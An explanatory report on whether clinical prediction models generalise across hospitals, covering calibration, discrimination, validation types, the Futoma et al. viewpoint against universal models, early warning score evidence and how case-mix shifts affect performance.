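# Can one clinical prediction model serve every patient population, or should hospitals train their own?

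## What does it mean for a clinical prediction model to generalise?

A clinical prediction model is a rule for estimating the probability of an outcome from a patient's recorded characteristics. The outcome may be a condition the patient already has, such as a malignant tumour, or a future event, such as sepsis, readmission or death. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few are in routine use, often because nobody has properly tested them on the kind of patients they would be used for.

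Every clinical prediction model is developed on a particular set of patients, and a hospital that wants to use it treats different ones. The hospital can use the model unchanged, adjust it, or train its own. The choice depends on what it means for a model to work elsewhere, which can be defined in more than one way.

### From a patient's record to an alert

The traditional form of a prediction model is logistic regression, which is simple enough to work by hand. (Newer models use random forests or neural networks, but what comes out is still a probability.) *Predicting survival in patients with acute decompensated heart failure* gives an example with three predictors, for patients whose failing heart no longer pumps enough blood to the organs. It estimates the chance of death within 28 days from age in years, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues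 run short of oxygen). The model first adds up a weighted score:

z = −5.789 + 0.0584 × age + 0.722 × creatinine + 0.165 × lactate

and then converts the score into a probability:

p = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))

A 50-year-old with a creatinine of 2 and a lactate of 3 has a z of −0.93 and a 28% probability of death. For a 70-year-old with the same blood results, z is 0.24 and the probability is 56%. The score z is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra year of age multiplies the odds of death by the same factor, about 1.06. Training the model means finding the four numbers in the first equation that best fit the training patients. The intercept, −5.789, sets the general level of risk, and the three coefficients set how much each predictor counts. Training on another hospital's patients would produce somewhat different numbers, and the case for or against a shared model depends largely on how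 different they would be.

The probability affects care only if it triggers an action, usually by crossing a threshold. The Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model used at hundreds of American hospitals, is a typical example. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at Stanford Hospital, where the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 measurements in the electronic record. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the patient's nurse and physician get an alert, meet for a short structured discussion and go through a checklist of possible causes.

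Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with patients just below it, who should otherwise have been much alike. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiopulmonary arrests (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They found no significant fall in deaths. The estimate covers the score, alert and meeting together, so the drop can't be credited to the model alone.

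### Ranking, calibration and the cost of errors

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic). This is the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their test data included 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which makes nearly 200,000 pairs of one woman from each group. ADNEX gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability in about 91% of those pairs, so its AUROC was 0.91.

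The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC at exactly 0.91, although no woman's predicted risk would then come near any sensible threshold for cancer surgery. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, therefore has to be measured separately. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the outcome.

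Fitting a logistic regression to new patients, with the old model's z as the only predictor, gives two numbers that summarise calibration.

- The calibration intercept is the amount one must add to every z to get the average risk right. Its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk: at −1, a predicted 30% corresponds to about 14% in reality.
- The calibration slope is the weight that z receives when the regression is free to choose it. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

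ADNEX had a calibration slope of 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but its intercept was 0.81 when it should have been near 0. Its predicted probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, while the actual number was 434.

Poor calibration changes who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

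Once a threshold is set, we can also count the model's correct and incorrect classifications. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours (sensitivity 95%) and did not flag 296 of the 460 benign ones (specificity 64%). A clinician looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is that the flagged patient has the outcome. This probability is the positive predictive value. For ADNEX it was 72%, because 414 of the 578 flagged tumours were malignant.

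Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and use it on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

| Per 1,000 patients | Outcome in 10% | Outcome in 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
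| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 = 47% | 16 of 114 = 14% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but about half of its alerts are correct at the first hospital, compared with one in seven at the second.

Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on what they cost, and net benefit brings that cost in. A surgeon who operates more extensively whenever the risk of cancer is 10% or higher is in effect accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. In general, at a threshold t:

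net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

For ADNEX this gives (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.443. Operating extensively on everyone would score 0.428, and operating on no one would score 0. So the model was worth using at that threshold despite its faulty intercept, but the margin was modest because nearly half the women had cancer.

### Testing at home, later and elsewhere

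A model nearly always looks better on the patients who trained it than on anyone else, because it has partly fitted their accidents. Internal validation corrects for this without leaving the original population. In cross-validation, for example, the developers split the data into five or ten parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Temporal validation uses later patients from the place where the model was trained. External validation uses patients from a place that supplied no training data. (De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, count temporal validation as a form of external validation, as many writers do. For a hospital deciding whether to train its own model the two are very different kinds of evidence.)

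When data come from many hospitals, researchers can also use internal-external cross-validation, in which they train the model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out.

In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put one model through the three basic tests. They trained it at a Shanghai hospital to predict which patients would stay more than four days after lung surgery, then applied it unchanged to the hospital's 2025 patients and to patients in Seoul.

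| Test | Patients | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal (Shanghai, 2021–2024) | 536 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Temporal (Shanghai, 2025) | 184 | 0.72 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| External (Seoul) | 626 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.57 |

The model held up over time but did poorly abroad. In Seoul the average predicted risk was nearly right, but a calibration slope of 0.57 means that the individual predictions were far too spread out. If this were the only error, a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to an actual risk of about 69%, and a predicted 10% to about 22%.

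### A matter of degree and of purpose

Ranking and calibration need not fail together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, built a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 580 patients and tried it on 100 at another centre. The AUROC was 0.71 at home and 0.72 away, yet the intercept at the second centre was −1.04, so the model badly overestimated risk there. (Only 25 of the 100 had the outcome, and the confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.83, so the ranking may have been less steady than it looks.)

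*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a much larger example, EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the rate the model predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC, which measures discrimination, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. Van Calster and colleagues say calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* reports the same pattern within a single hospital network, where moving a model from the main site to smaller ones changed discrimination mildly and harmed calibration more.

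Conversely, case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics at a site, can by itself make a sound model look worse. Suppose that half the patients at one hospital have a true risk of 5% and half a risk of 40%, and that the model gets every risk exactly right. Its AUROC is 0.75. At a second hospital, half the patients have a risk of 15% and half a risk of 25%, and the model is again exactly right. Its AUROC there is only 0.58, because the patients' risks are so similar that there is little to rank.

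How much a model's calibration error matters depends on the decision at stake. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a calibration slope of 0.72, well below the ideal of 1. Almost all the error was among patients with predicted risks above 20%, whom doctors would treat as high-risk anyway. Calibration was very good for predicted risks between 5% and 10%, where a prediction might change the treatment.

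Whether a model generalises also depends on who plans to use it. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, imagine a Manchester hospital that wants a heart attack prediction model for its own emergency patients with chest pain. This hospital would learn little from tests in other cities, and a careful internal validation on enough of its own patients may be all it needs. A London hospital interested in the same model would need a new test on London patients, even though the model is unchanged. A health service planning to use the model nationwide needs results from many hospitals, and has to consider how widely they vary as well as their average. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that one should never call a model "valid", only "valid for" a stated population and setting.

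They add, perhaps too strongly, that performance in one population gives little indication of performance in another. Collins and colleagues hold that each good result in a new place makes the next more likely, without guaranteeing it. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients. Its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 as its developers left out one British region after another. How well a good result predicts performance elsewhere seems to depend on how similar the populations are. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, found that models were better calibrated the more closely their training cohort resembled the new one.

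A model can generalise to some of a hospital's patients but not others. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Houterman (2026) sorted outside patients by their similarity to those used to develop the models. Some models that had looked poor overall did as well in certain subgroups as they had in internal validation.

### The four options

A hospital can get a prediction model in four main ways. A local model is trained only on data from the hospital or health system that will use it. A pooled model is a single model trained on the combined data of several hospitals. An imported model is developed elsewhere and used without change. Stanford, for example, checked the Epic index on 6,232 of its own patients and chose the alert threshold, but kept the vendor's algorithm. An adapted model is also developed elsewhere, but the hospital re-estimates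 some or all of its parameters on local data.

These categories overlap. A pooled model is also an imported one for any hospital that contributed no data to it. Adaptation ranges from recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked, to re-estimating every coefficient, which keeps little of the original model except its choice of predictors and produces something close to a local model.

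*Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* compares several of these on the same 348 patients, 73 of whom had no tumour left after treatment. An imported model with six predictors had an AUROC of 0.62 and a calibration slope of 0.57. Refitting the same predictors to the local patients did no better, with an AUROC of 0.60 after correction for overfitting. Recalibration brought the predicted risks into line with observed outcomes, but they then ranged only from about 12% to 31%, too narrow to separate patients who would respond from those who would not.

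## Why do Futoma and colleagues call universal models a myth?

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, a four-page opinion piece in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue that a model should be judged by its usefulness in one hospital. They say journals and software vendors care too much about whether a model works at other hospitals, and too little about whether it helps patients where clinicians use it. They don't deny that some models work well at other hospitals, but they call universality a myth "more often" than not. The piece has no new data and relies on two invented stories, a panel of mostly hypothetical threats and a handful of citations, so a reader has to check both the reasoning and the citations.

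### Dr Lee and the two hospitals

The first story takes place early in the covid-19 pandemic. A colleague asks Dr Lee, an American intensive-care physician, whether the team can use the hospital's new mortality model to decide which patients get scarce resources such as ventilators. Lee is about to say yes, but then wonders whether findings from patients in China and Italy several months earlier still hold in his unit, given that practice differs between hospitals and guidelines keep changing.

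Hospitals differ in their practices as well as their patients. Many people who die in intensive care die after their doctors stop treatment, a decision that depends partly on what the patient would have wanted. Futoma and colleagues conclude that a model of hospital death largely predicts who will have treatment withdrawn. Its rules therefore reflect the practices of the hospital that supplied the data.

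This story supports local models less than it seems to. A model trained in Lee's own unit would learn his colleagues' decisions about withdrawing treatment. It might well predict deaths there more accurately than a model from Italy. But it would be the wrong tool for rationing ventilators wherever its data came from, because using it that way would turn past decisions to stop treatment into reasons to deny it to similar patients.

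In the second story, hospital A, a large referral centre, builds a model to flag patients at high risk of a diarrhoeal infection that spreads in hospitals. A prospective study there finds that the model helps infection-control staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the same model and gets poor results. An investigation traces the problem to antibiotic stewardship, a policy controlling how doctors prescribe antibiotics, which hospital A has and hospital B lacks.

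Futoma and colleagues don't explain how the missing policy spoils the predictions, but a hypothetical example shows one way. Suppose doctors at hospital A need approval to prescribe certain powerful antibiotics, and only 50 of every 1,000 patients, all very ill, receive them. If 10 of those 50 catch the infection, the model learns to associate these drugs with a 20% risk. At hospital B, doctors give the same drugs to 400 of every 1,000 patients, many of them only mildly ill, and 24 of the 400 catch the infection, which is 6%. A model that flags everyone on these drugs would flag eight times as many patients per 1,000 at hospital B as at hospital A, and only about one in 17 of the flags at hospital B would be correct.

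Futoma and colleagues say that hospital A should of course keep using its model, and they are surely right. Hospital A has tested the model on its own later patients, and nothing that happens at hospital B changes that result.

*Machine Learning in Health Care* mentions a similar real case, in which researchers tested a model of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, at two academic medical centres. Some of the top risk factors at one centre were protective at the other. A predictor's effect can change direction depending on the other predictors in the model, so the same exposure didn't necessarily harm patients at one centre and protect them at the other. Still, the case shows that even hospitals of the same type can differ this much. *Machine Learning in Health Care* also concludes, like the viewpoint, that a model valid only locally can still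 support local decisions.

### The argument step by step

The argument can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A clinical prediction model is worth having if it improves care for the patients of the hospital that uses it.
2. What a model learns depends on local circumstances, including how clinicians treat patients and record data, and current models typically can't detect that those circumstances have changed.
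3. For many predictions, circumstances vary so much between hospitals that no single model can work well in all of them. Demanding one often means giving up strong performance at one site for mediocre or poor performance at many.
4. A model that has proved itself on a hospital's later patients can improve care there, whether or not it works anywhere else.
5. Therefore, hospitals and journals should ask whether a model is useful in the specific case. Where practice varies a lot, hospitals should use "local data to create local inferences for local patients and clinicians".

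The recommendation that a hospital should test a model on its own patients follows from the first and fourth premises alone. The recommendation about training also depends on how large the differences between hospitals are, and on whether one hospital has enough data to train a model.

The statistician Van Calster and colleagues have argued independently that we should expect such differences in a model's performance, because patient populations and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. Futoma and colleagues give their own list of reasons in a panel of six threats.

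| Threat | Examples in the panel |
| --- | --- |
| Practice changes over time | Intensive care units start ventilating patients with smaller breaths, which improves survival; blood services start removing white cells from donated blood |
| Practice differs between health systems | Hospitals admit covid-19 patients to intensive care by different criteria, depending on demand and capacity |
| Patient demographics | Developers train a model of covid-19 hospitalisation in Italy, which has many older people, and apply it in a younger country |
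| Genetic make-up and forms of disease | Some forms of sepsis, or of acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung failure), are more common in one setting than in another |
| Hardware and software | Bedside monitors sample signals at different rates; CT scanners produce different images |
| Environmental, social, political and cultural conditions | A country with few resources uses an American model of neurological outcomes in premature babies; a pandemic strains a health system and changes who catches infections in hospital |

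Futoma and colleagues don't estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in any of the panel's examples, and they overstate some of them. They say that the Italian model "will not do well" in a country with a different age distribution. But if the model uses age as a predictor, and age has the same effect in both countries, it can still give a 30-year-old the right risk, whatever the share of older people in the population. For the change in donated blood, they say that older models need recalibration, which is much less work than training a new model. Changes in practice over time are also as much a problem for a hospital's own model as for one trained elsewhere.

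### What the viewpoint concedes

Futoma and colleagues allow exceptions. They think some medical imaging models, such as those that detect diabetic retinopathy (a form of eye damage) from photographs of the retina, might work across broad geographical areas. More generally, they accept that aiming for one model may make sense where the signal is strong and sites vary little.

They add that imaging has its own problems with transfer, and the retinopathy example shows this. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* (Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) cites a Google retinopathy algorithm that performed poorly in badly lit eye clinics in Thailand. Diabetes may damage the retina in much the same way everywhere, but the algorithm's only input is a photograph, whose quality depends on the clinic.

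When researchers want to understand a disease, their findings should be broadly valid. If they are looking for blood markers that predict a dangerous immune reaction to covid-19, for example, the results shouldn't depend on which device took the measurements. Futoma and colleagues treat bedside prediction differently because information about local practice often makes those predictions more accurate.

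Despite their title, Futoma and colleagues see uses for both pooled data and imported models. Developing a model on data from many hospitals may capture the differences between sites and so help the model work better elsewhere. Such data are also the only way to check whether a model works at a new institution. Hospital A's model might also suit hospital C, a neighbouring referral centre with very similar practices.

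Every model in clinical use must keep working on new patients at its own site, so staff have to monitor it and update it when practice changes. If hospital A ended its antibiotic policy, for example, it would need to update its model. Systems that continually retrain themselves could in theory solve many of these problems, but Futoma and colleagues warn that such systems would raise enormous regulatory difficulties.

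Finally, they suggest that the method of building a model may transfer to another hospital even when the model doesn't. What hospital A learns about preparing data and training, testing and monitoring a model could help hospital B build and monitor one for its own patients.

### Sharing recipes instead of models

Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, based a proposal on much the same idea. *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes how hospitals would share "recipes", the steps for training and evaluating a model on local data. A recipe could be a written playbook, a software toolkit or a data science notebook. Shah expects that, as the tools improve, helping hospitals train their own models will become easier than forcing one model to work everywhere.

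Shah also says that a model that predicts a physiological result from physiological measurements should be valid everywhere, and that he wouldn't trust one that wasn't. His example is the pooled cohort equations, an American model of ten-year cardiovascular risk. He doesn't expect this of models that depend on how hospitals operate, among which he includes models that predict readmission, sepsis and death. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, he would suspect that something was wrong with it.

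The rule is a useful first guess, but even a biological model can need local correction. The Framingham model relies mostly on physiological predictors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it substantially overestimated cardiovascular risk in British patients. Even if heart disease develops by the same mechanisms everywhere, its frequency can vary because diet, smoking and treatment differ between countries and decades.

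Shah insists that hospitals test every model they buy or build, and his later work emphasizes testing more than local training. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), a letter he co-signed, repeats the Palo Alto and Mumbai comparison. But it recommends testing a model at each site before use and regularly afterwards, and fine-tuning it on local data, which produces what this report calls an adapted model.

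### Does local use require local training?

The story of the two hospitals shows that hospital A's model may not work at hospital B. Even so, hospital A might get a better model by training on its own records and those of ten other hospitals with similar antibiotic policies than by training on its own records alone. The viewpoint doesn't compare these options or discuss how many patients a hospital needs to train its own model.

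If a hospital could train a model on unlimited data from its own patients, using the same predictors and type of model as a shared one, the local model would never perform worse there than the shared model, because local training could have picked the shared model too. In that idealised sense, Futoma and colleagues are right that a model that must suit every hospital loses some performance at each.

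Hospitals have limited data, so a local model partly fits chance patterns in the few patients it was trained on. A shared model has less of this problem but is affected more by real differences between hospitals. Which error is larger has to be measured, and the results are mixed. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found that models trained at other hospitals ranked patients better than local models did, even when the local samples were large. *FoMoH* (2025), by contrast, found that a model pretrained on Stanford's health records did worse at a second medical centre than the same kind of model pretrained there. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also reports that simple local models often beat complex imported ones.

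### What the studies of early warning scores show

Futoma and colleagues call the trade-off between how well a model works locally and how broadly it applies "inherent", citing three works on early warning scores. These scores combine vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure to identify hospital patients who are getting worse. Two of the works are reviews, and the third is a study of one score at two American hospitals.

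That score was NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, which Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012. The American hospitals, one academic and one community, built it into their electronic records with automatic alerts. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not fall significantly, and nurses generally ignored the alerts. Only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital were followed by an event within 12 hours. The score predicted better when the researchers re-estimated its weights on the hospitals' own data.

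This is the most direct support the three works give for the claimed trade-off, but NEWS may be weak for reasons unrelated to its breadth. It is a simple points score, and experts chose its variables and weights by consensus. Fitting the weights to any large set of patients might have improved it.

A comparison at Duke University has the same problem. O'Brien, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of an In-Hospital Optimized Early Warning Score*, trained a model on three years of local data that reached an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.740 for NEWS. This result supports training one's own model, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from using local patients, because the Duke model was also more sophisticated and updated each patient's risk over time.

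The older of the two reviews fits the trade-off poorly. In *Strengths and limitations of Early Warning Scores*, Downey, Tahir and colleagues (2017) examined 232 studies and listed use across specialties and countries among the scores' strengths. British hospitals had introduced their own scores, and the resulting variation led to calls for a national one. NEWS was created in response, so the health service moved from local models to a shared one.

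The results from abroad are mixed. In a poorly resourced Ugandan hospital, a British score predicted death within 24 hours about as well as it did in rich countries, although Shah wouldn't expect a model to predict outcomes such as death equally well at different sites. A related score did little better than chance in Malawi, where its sensitivity for death within three days was 59% and its specificity 56%. The researchers there advised hospitals in similar settings to test such scores locally before adopting them.

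Downey and colleagues do report one trade-off, between general scores and scores for a particular disease. Among 419 patients with pneumonia, a pneumonia score called CURB65 had a sensitivity of 71% for death, compared with 52% for a general early warning score, at nearly the same specificity. CURB65 gains accuracy by covering fewer diseases, but it is meant for pneumonia patients at any hospital, so the comparison doesn't show whether covering fewer hospitals would also help. The review also left out studies that developed or validated scores, and those are the studies where one would look for a comparison of local and shared models.

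In the newer review, *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) instead blame the scores' weaknesses on how researchers built and tested them. They covered 95 studies in which researchers developed a score or tested one on outside patients, and rated every study at high risk of bias. In the outside tests the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. A quarter of those tests included fewer than 35 patients with the outcome, and the studies predicted different outcomes over different periods. There were too few direct comparisons to combine the results. The wide AUROC range doesn't prove that scores can't work at new hospitals, because a score can fail there if it was badly built, or appear to fail if it was badly tested.

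More recent evidence that one model can perform well at quite different hospitals also counts against an unavoidable trade-off. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, ranging from major academic centres to small community hospitals. A machine learning model called eCART had an AUROC of 0.895 overall and consistently led at the individual hospitals. NEWS, a simple score from another country, reached 0.829, ahead of the Epic Deterioration Index, which is built into the hospitals' own record software and reached 0.808. However, Churpek helped to develop eCART, the hospitals all belong to one health system, and the study included no locally trained model, which might have done better still.

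The three cited works therefore show that some widely used scores perform poorly in some places and that local data can improve them. None shows that the scores perform poorly because they were intended for use at many hospitals.

### Failure elsewhere as a warning

No journal seems to have published a direct reply to the viewpoint, but other researchers have defended the standard it criticises. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, hold that a prediction model must generalise to patients in new settings to be useful. One of their reasons is that testing a model elsewhere helps expose spurious relationships in its training data.

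This objection is serious, as the two hospitals illustrate. Hospital A's model depended on the antibiotic policy from the start, but only hospital B's attempt to use the model revealed this. Otherwise, the staff at hospital A might have learned of the dependence only after they had changed their policy and the predictions had gone wrong. Hospital A can reasonably keep using the model, but it should want to know why the model failed at hospital B.

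The best answer in the viewpoint is that we should ask whether a model is "right for the right reasons". Futoma and colleagues recall a well-known finding that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because they received more intensive care. A model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk would predict accurately as long as that care continued. But if doctors relied on the model to send asthma patients home, they would take away the care that had kept those patients alive.

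External validation could miss this error. If every hospital gives asthma patients intensive care, the model will pass at all of them. Success elsewhere therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe to act on, and Futoma and colleagues have good reason to say that understanding a model matters more than how many datasets it has worked on. Their answer is still incomplete, because they don't explain how a hospital should discover what a complex model relies on. One practical way is to test the model at a hospital where care is different.

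Useful local patterns can also be hard to tell from artefacts. For example, a doctor's decision to order a blood test often depends on how ill the patient looked, but also on the hospital's routines. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained models to detect sepsis at one American hospital, with and without information on which measurements staff had taken, and tested them at another.

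Information about local practice improved both ranking and calibration at the second hospital when the models made predictions from a patient's whole record at the end of the stay. When they had to make a prediction every hour, as they would in real use, this information slightly lowered the AUROC and led to earlier detection but more false alarms. Information about local practice can therefore remain useful at another hospital, but it can lose its value when the model is used differently.

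Leo Anthony Celi, one of the viewpoint's senior authors, soon gave external validation a larger role. In *Generalisability through local validation*, Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) discuss an eye-imaging model from South Korea and worry that regions with little data will lose out as machine learning spreads. They accept that hospitals can use models from existing datasets if someone first validates and recalibrates them for each group of patients. They also ask for external validation on diverse populations where possible, especially when a model comes from a single centre. A small rural hospital like hospital B may see only a few dozen of these infections a year, so checking and correcting someone else's model could be much more realistic than training its own.

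## Why does the same model perform differently in different places?

Before a hospital tries to correct a model trained elsewhere, it needs some idea of what has gone wrong. Its patients may differ from those in the training data, the outcome may be rarer, better treatment may have made a warning sign less dangerous, or staff may record that sign differently. Each of these has a different effect on AUROC and calibration, which basic probability can explain.

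### Two ways to describe the same patients

Let x stand for a patient's recorded characteristics and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the share of a hospital's patients with each combination of the two. There are two ways to write it:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In the first form, p(x) is the case mix and p(y | x) is the risk of the outcome among patients with given characteristics. In the second, p(y) is the frequency of the outcome, and p(x | y) describes the characteristics of patients with the outcome and of patients without it.

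Calibration depends on p(y | x), because that is the probability a predicted risk should match. The AUROC depends on p(x | y), because it compares the scores of patients who have the outcome with the scores of patients who don't. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses these facts to prove two results. If p(x) changes but p(y | x) doesn't, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, provided the new hospital has no kinds of patients that the first one lacked. If p(y) changes but p(x | y) doesn't, the AUROC stays the same.

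As an example, an invented model predicts a patient's risk from a single sign, giving 60% if the sign is present and 10% if it is absent. At the home hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have the sign, and both predicted risks are exactly right. The sign's sensitivity is 60% (120 of the 200 patients with the outcome have it), and its specificity is 90% (720 of the 800 patients without the outcome lack it). When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.75. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time at a new hospital, again with 1,000 patients.

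| What differs at the new hospital | Outcome among patients with the sign (model predicts 60%) | Outcome among patients without it (model predicts 10%) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 120 of 200 = 60% | 80 of 800 = 10% | 0.75 |
| Fewer patients have the sign | 30 of 50 = 60% | 95 of 950 = 10% | 0.61 |
| The outcome is a quarter as common | 30 of 125 = 24% | 20 of 875 = 2% | 0.75 |
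| Treatment halves the risk of patients with the sign | 60 of 200 = 30% | 80 of 800 = 10% | 0.63 |
| Staff record the sign in only half of those who have it | 60 of 100 = 60% | 140 of 900 = 16% | 0.63 |
| Staff record only half of the outcomes | 60 of 200 = 30% | 40 of 800 = 5% | 0.72 |

### When patients resemble one another

The model in the second row of the table is also correct, but its AUROC falls to 0.61 because it gives 950 of the patients the same risk and so cannot rank them against each other. Training a local model on the same predictor would not help, because no ranking based on a set of predictors can beat ranking by the true risk p(y | x). The hospital would need more informative predictors.

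A study cited by Van Calster and colleagues tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on outside data and found that the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After adjusting for differences in patient characteristics, it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. The outside data came from clinical trials, which tend to select similar patients, so the share could well be smaller between two ordinary hospitals.

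### When the outcome is rarer or more common

In the third row, the sign is as common as before both among patients with the outcome and among those without it, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But the model now predicts about 163 outcomes when only 50 occur. All its predicted odds are too high by the same factor, 4.75, so changing the intercept alone would correct both predicted risks.

According to van Amsterdam, whether hospitals differ mainly in p(x) or in p(y) depends on whether patient characteristics cause the outcome or the outcome causes them. In prognosis, characteristics such as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. Hospitals then differ in how old or ill their patients are, but patients with the same characteristics may face the same risk everywhere. We should therefore expect the AUROC of prognostic models to vary between sites. In diagnosis, the disease produces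 the symptoms, so hospitals differ in how many patients have the disease, and we should expect calibration to vary.

Van Amsterdam checked this on 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC was indeed about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models. The data also had no calibration figures, so half of the theory remains untested.

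In practice, patient populations rarely differ in only one way. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, researchers tested several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model had a higher AUROC at the oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the other centres (0.85 to 0.93). The higher frequency of malignancy can't explain this by itself, because the AUROC doesn't depend on it. Something else about the patients, tumours or examinations must have differed too. Among the nine largest centres, for example, the average age ranged from 43 to 56, and even the Italian oncology centres differed from one another in their patients' ages and tumour sizes.

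EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, is a prognostic model, so in theory a change in case mix alone should have left its calibration intact. Instead, its calibration worsened while its AUROC held steady. The predicted death rate rose while the actual rate fell, so the risk of death for patients with the same predictor values, p(y | x), must have fallen.

Van Amsterdam also argues that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both stable across sites, the sites weren't meaningfully different, so the result is little evidence of robustness. This is slightly too strong, because very different sites can coincidentally give the same results, as van Amsterdam concedes in a footnote. In the invented example, a hospital where 600 of 1,000 patients have the sign would again give an AUROC of 0.75 and perfect calibration. Still, equal performance at two hospitals is hard to interpret without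 knowing how different the hospitals were.

### When the same characteristics carry a different risk

In the fourth row, the new hospital treats patients with the sign so well that their risk is 30% instead of 60%. This worsens both the model's ranking and its calibration. With only one predictor, the hospital can only correct the predicted risks. A model with many predictors may also rank patients in the wrong order, because some predictors have lost importance and others haven't. The hospital can then improve the ranking by using local data to estimate how much each predictor matters there.

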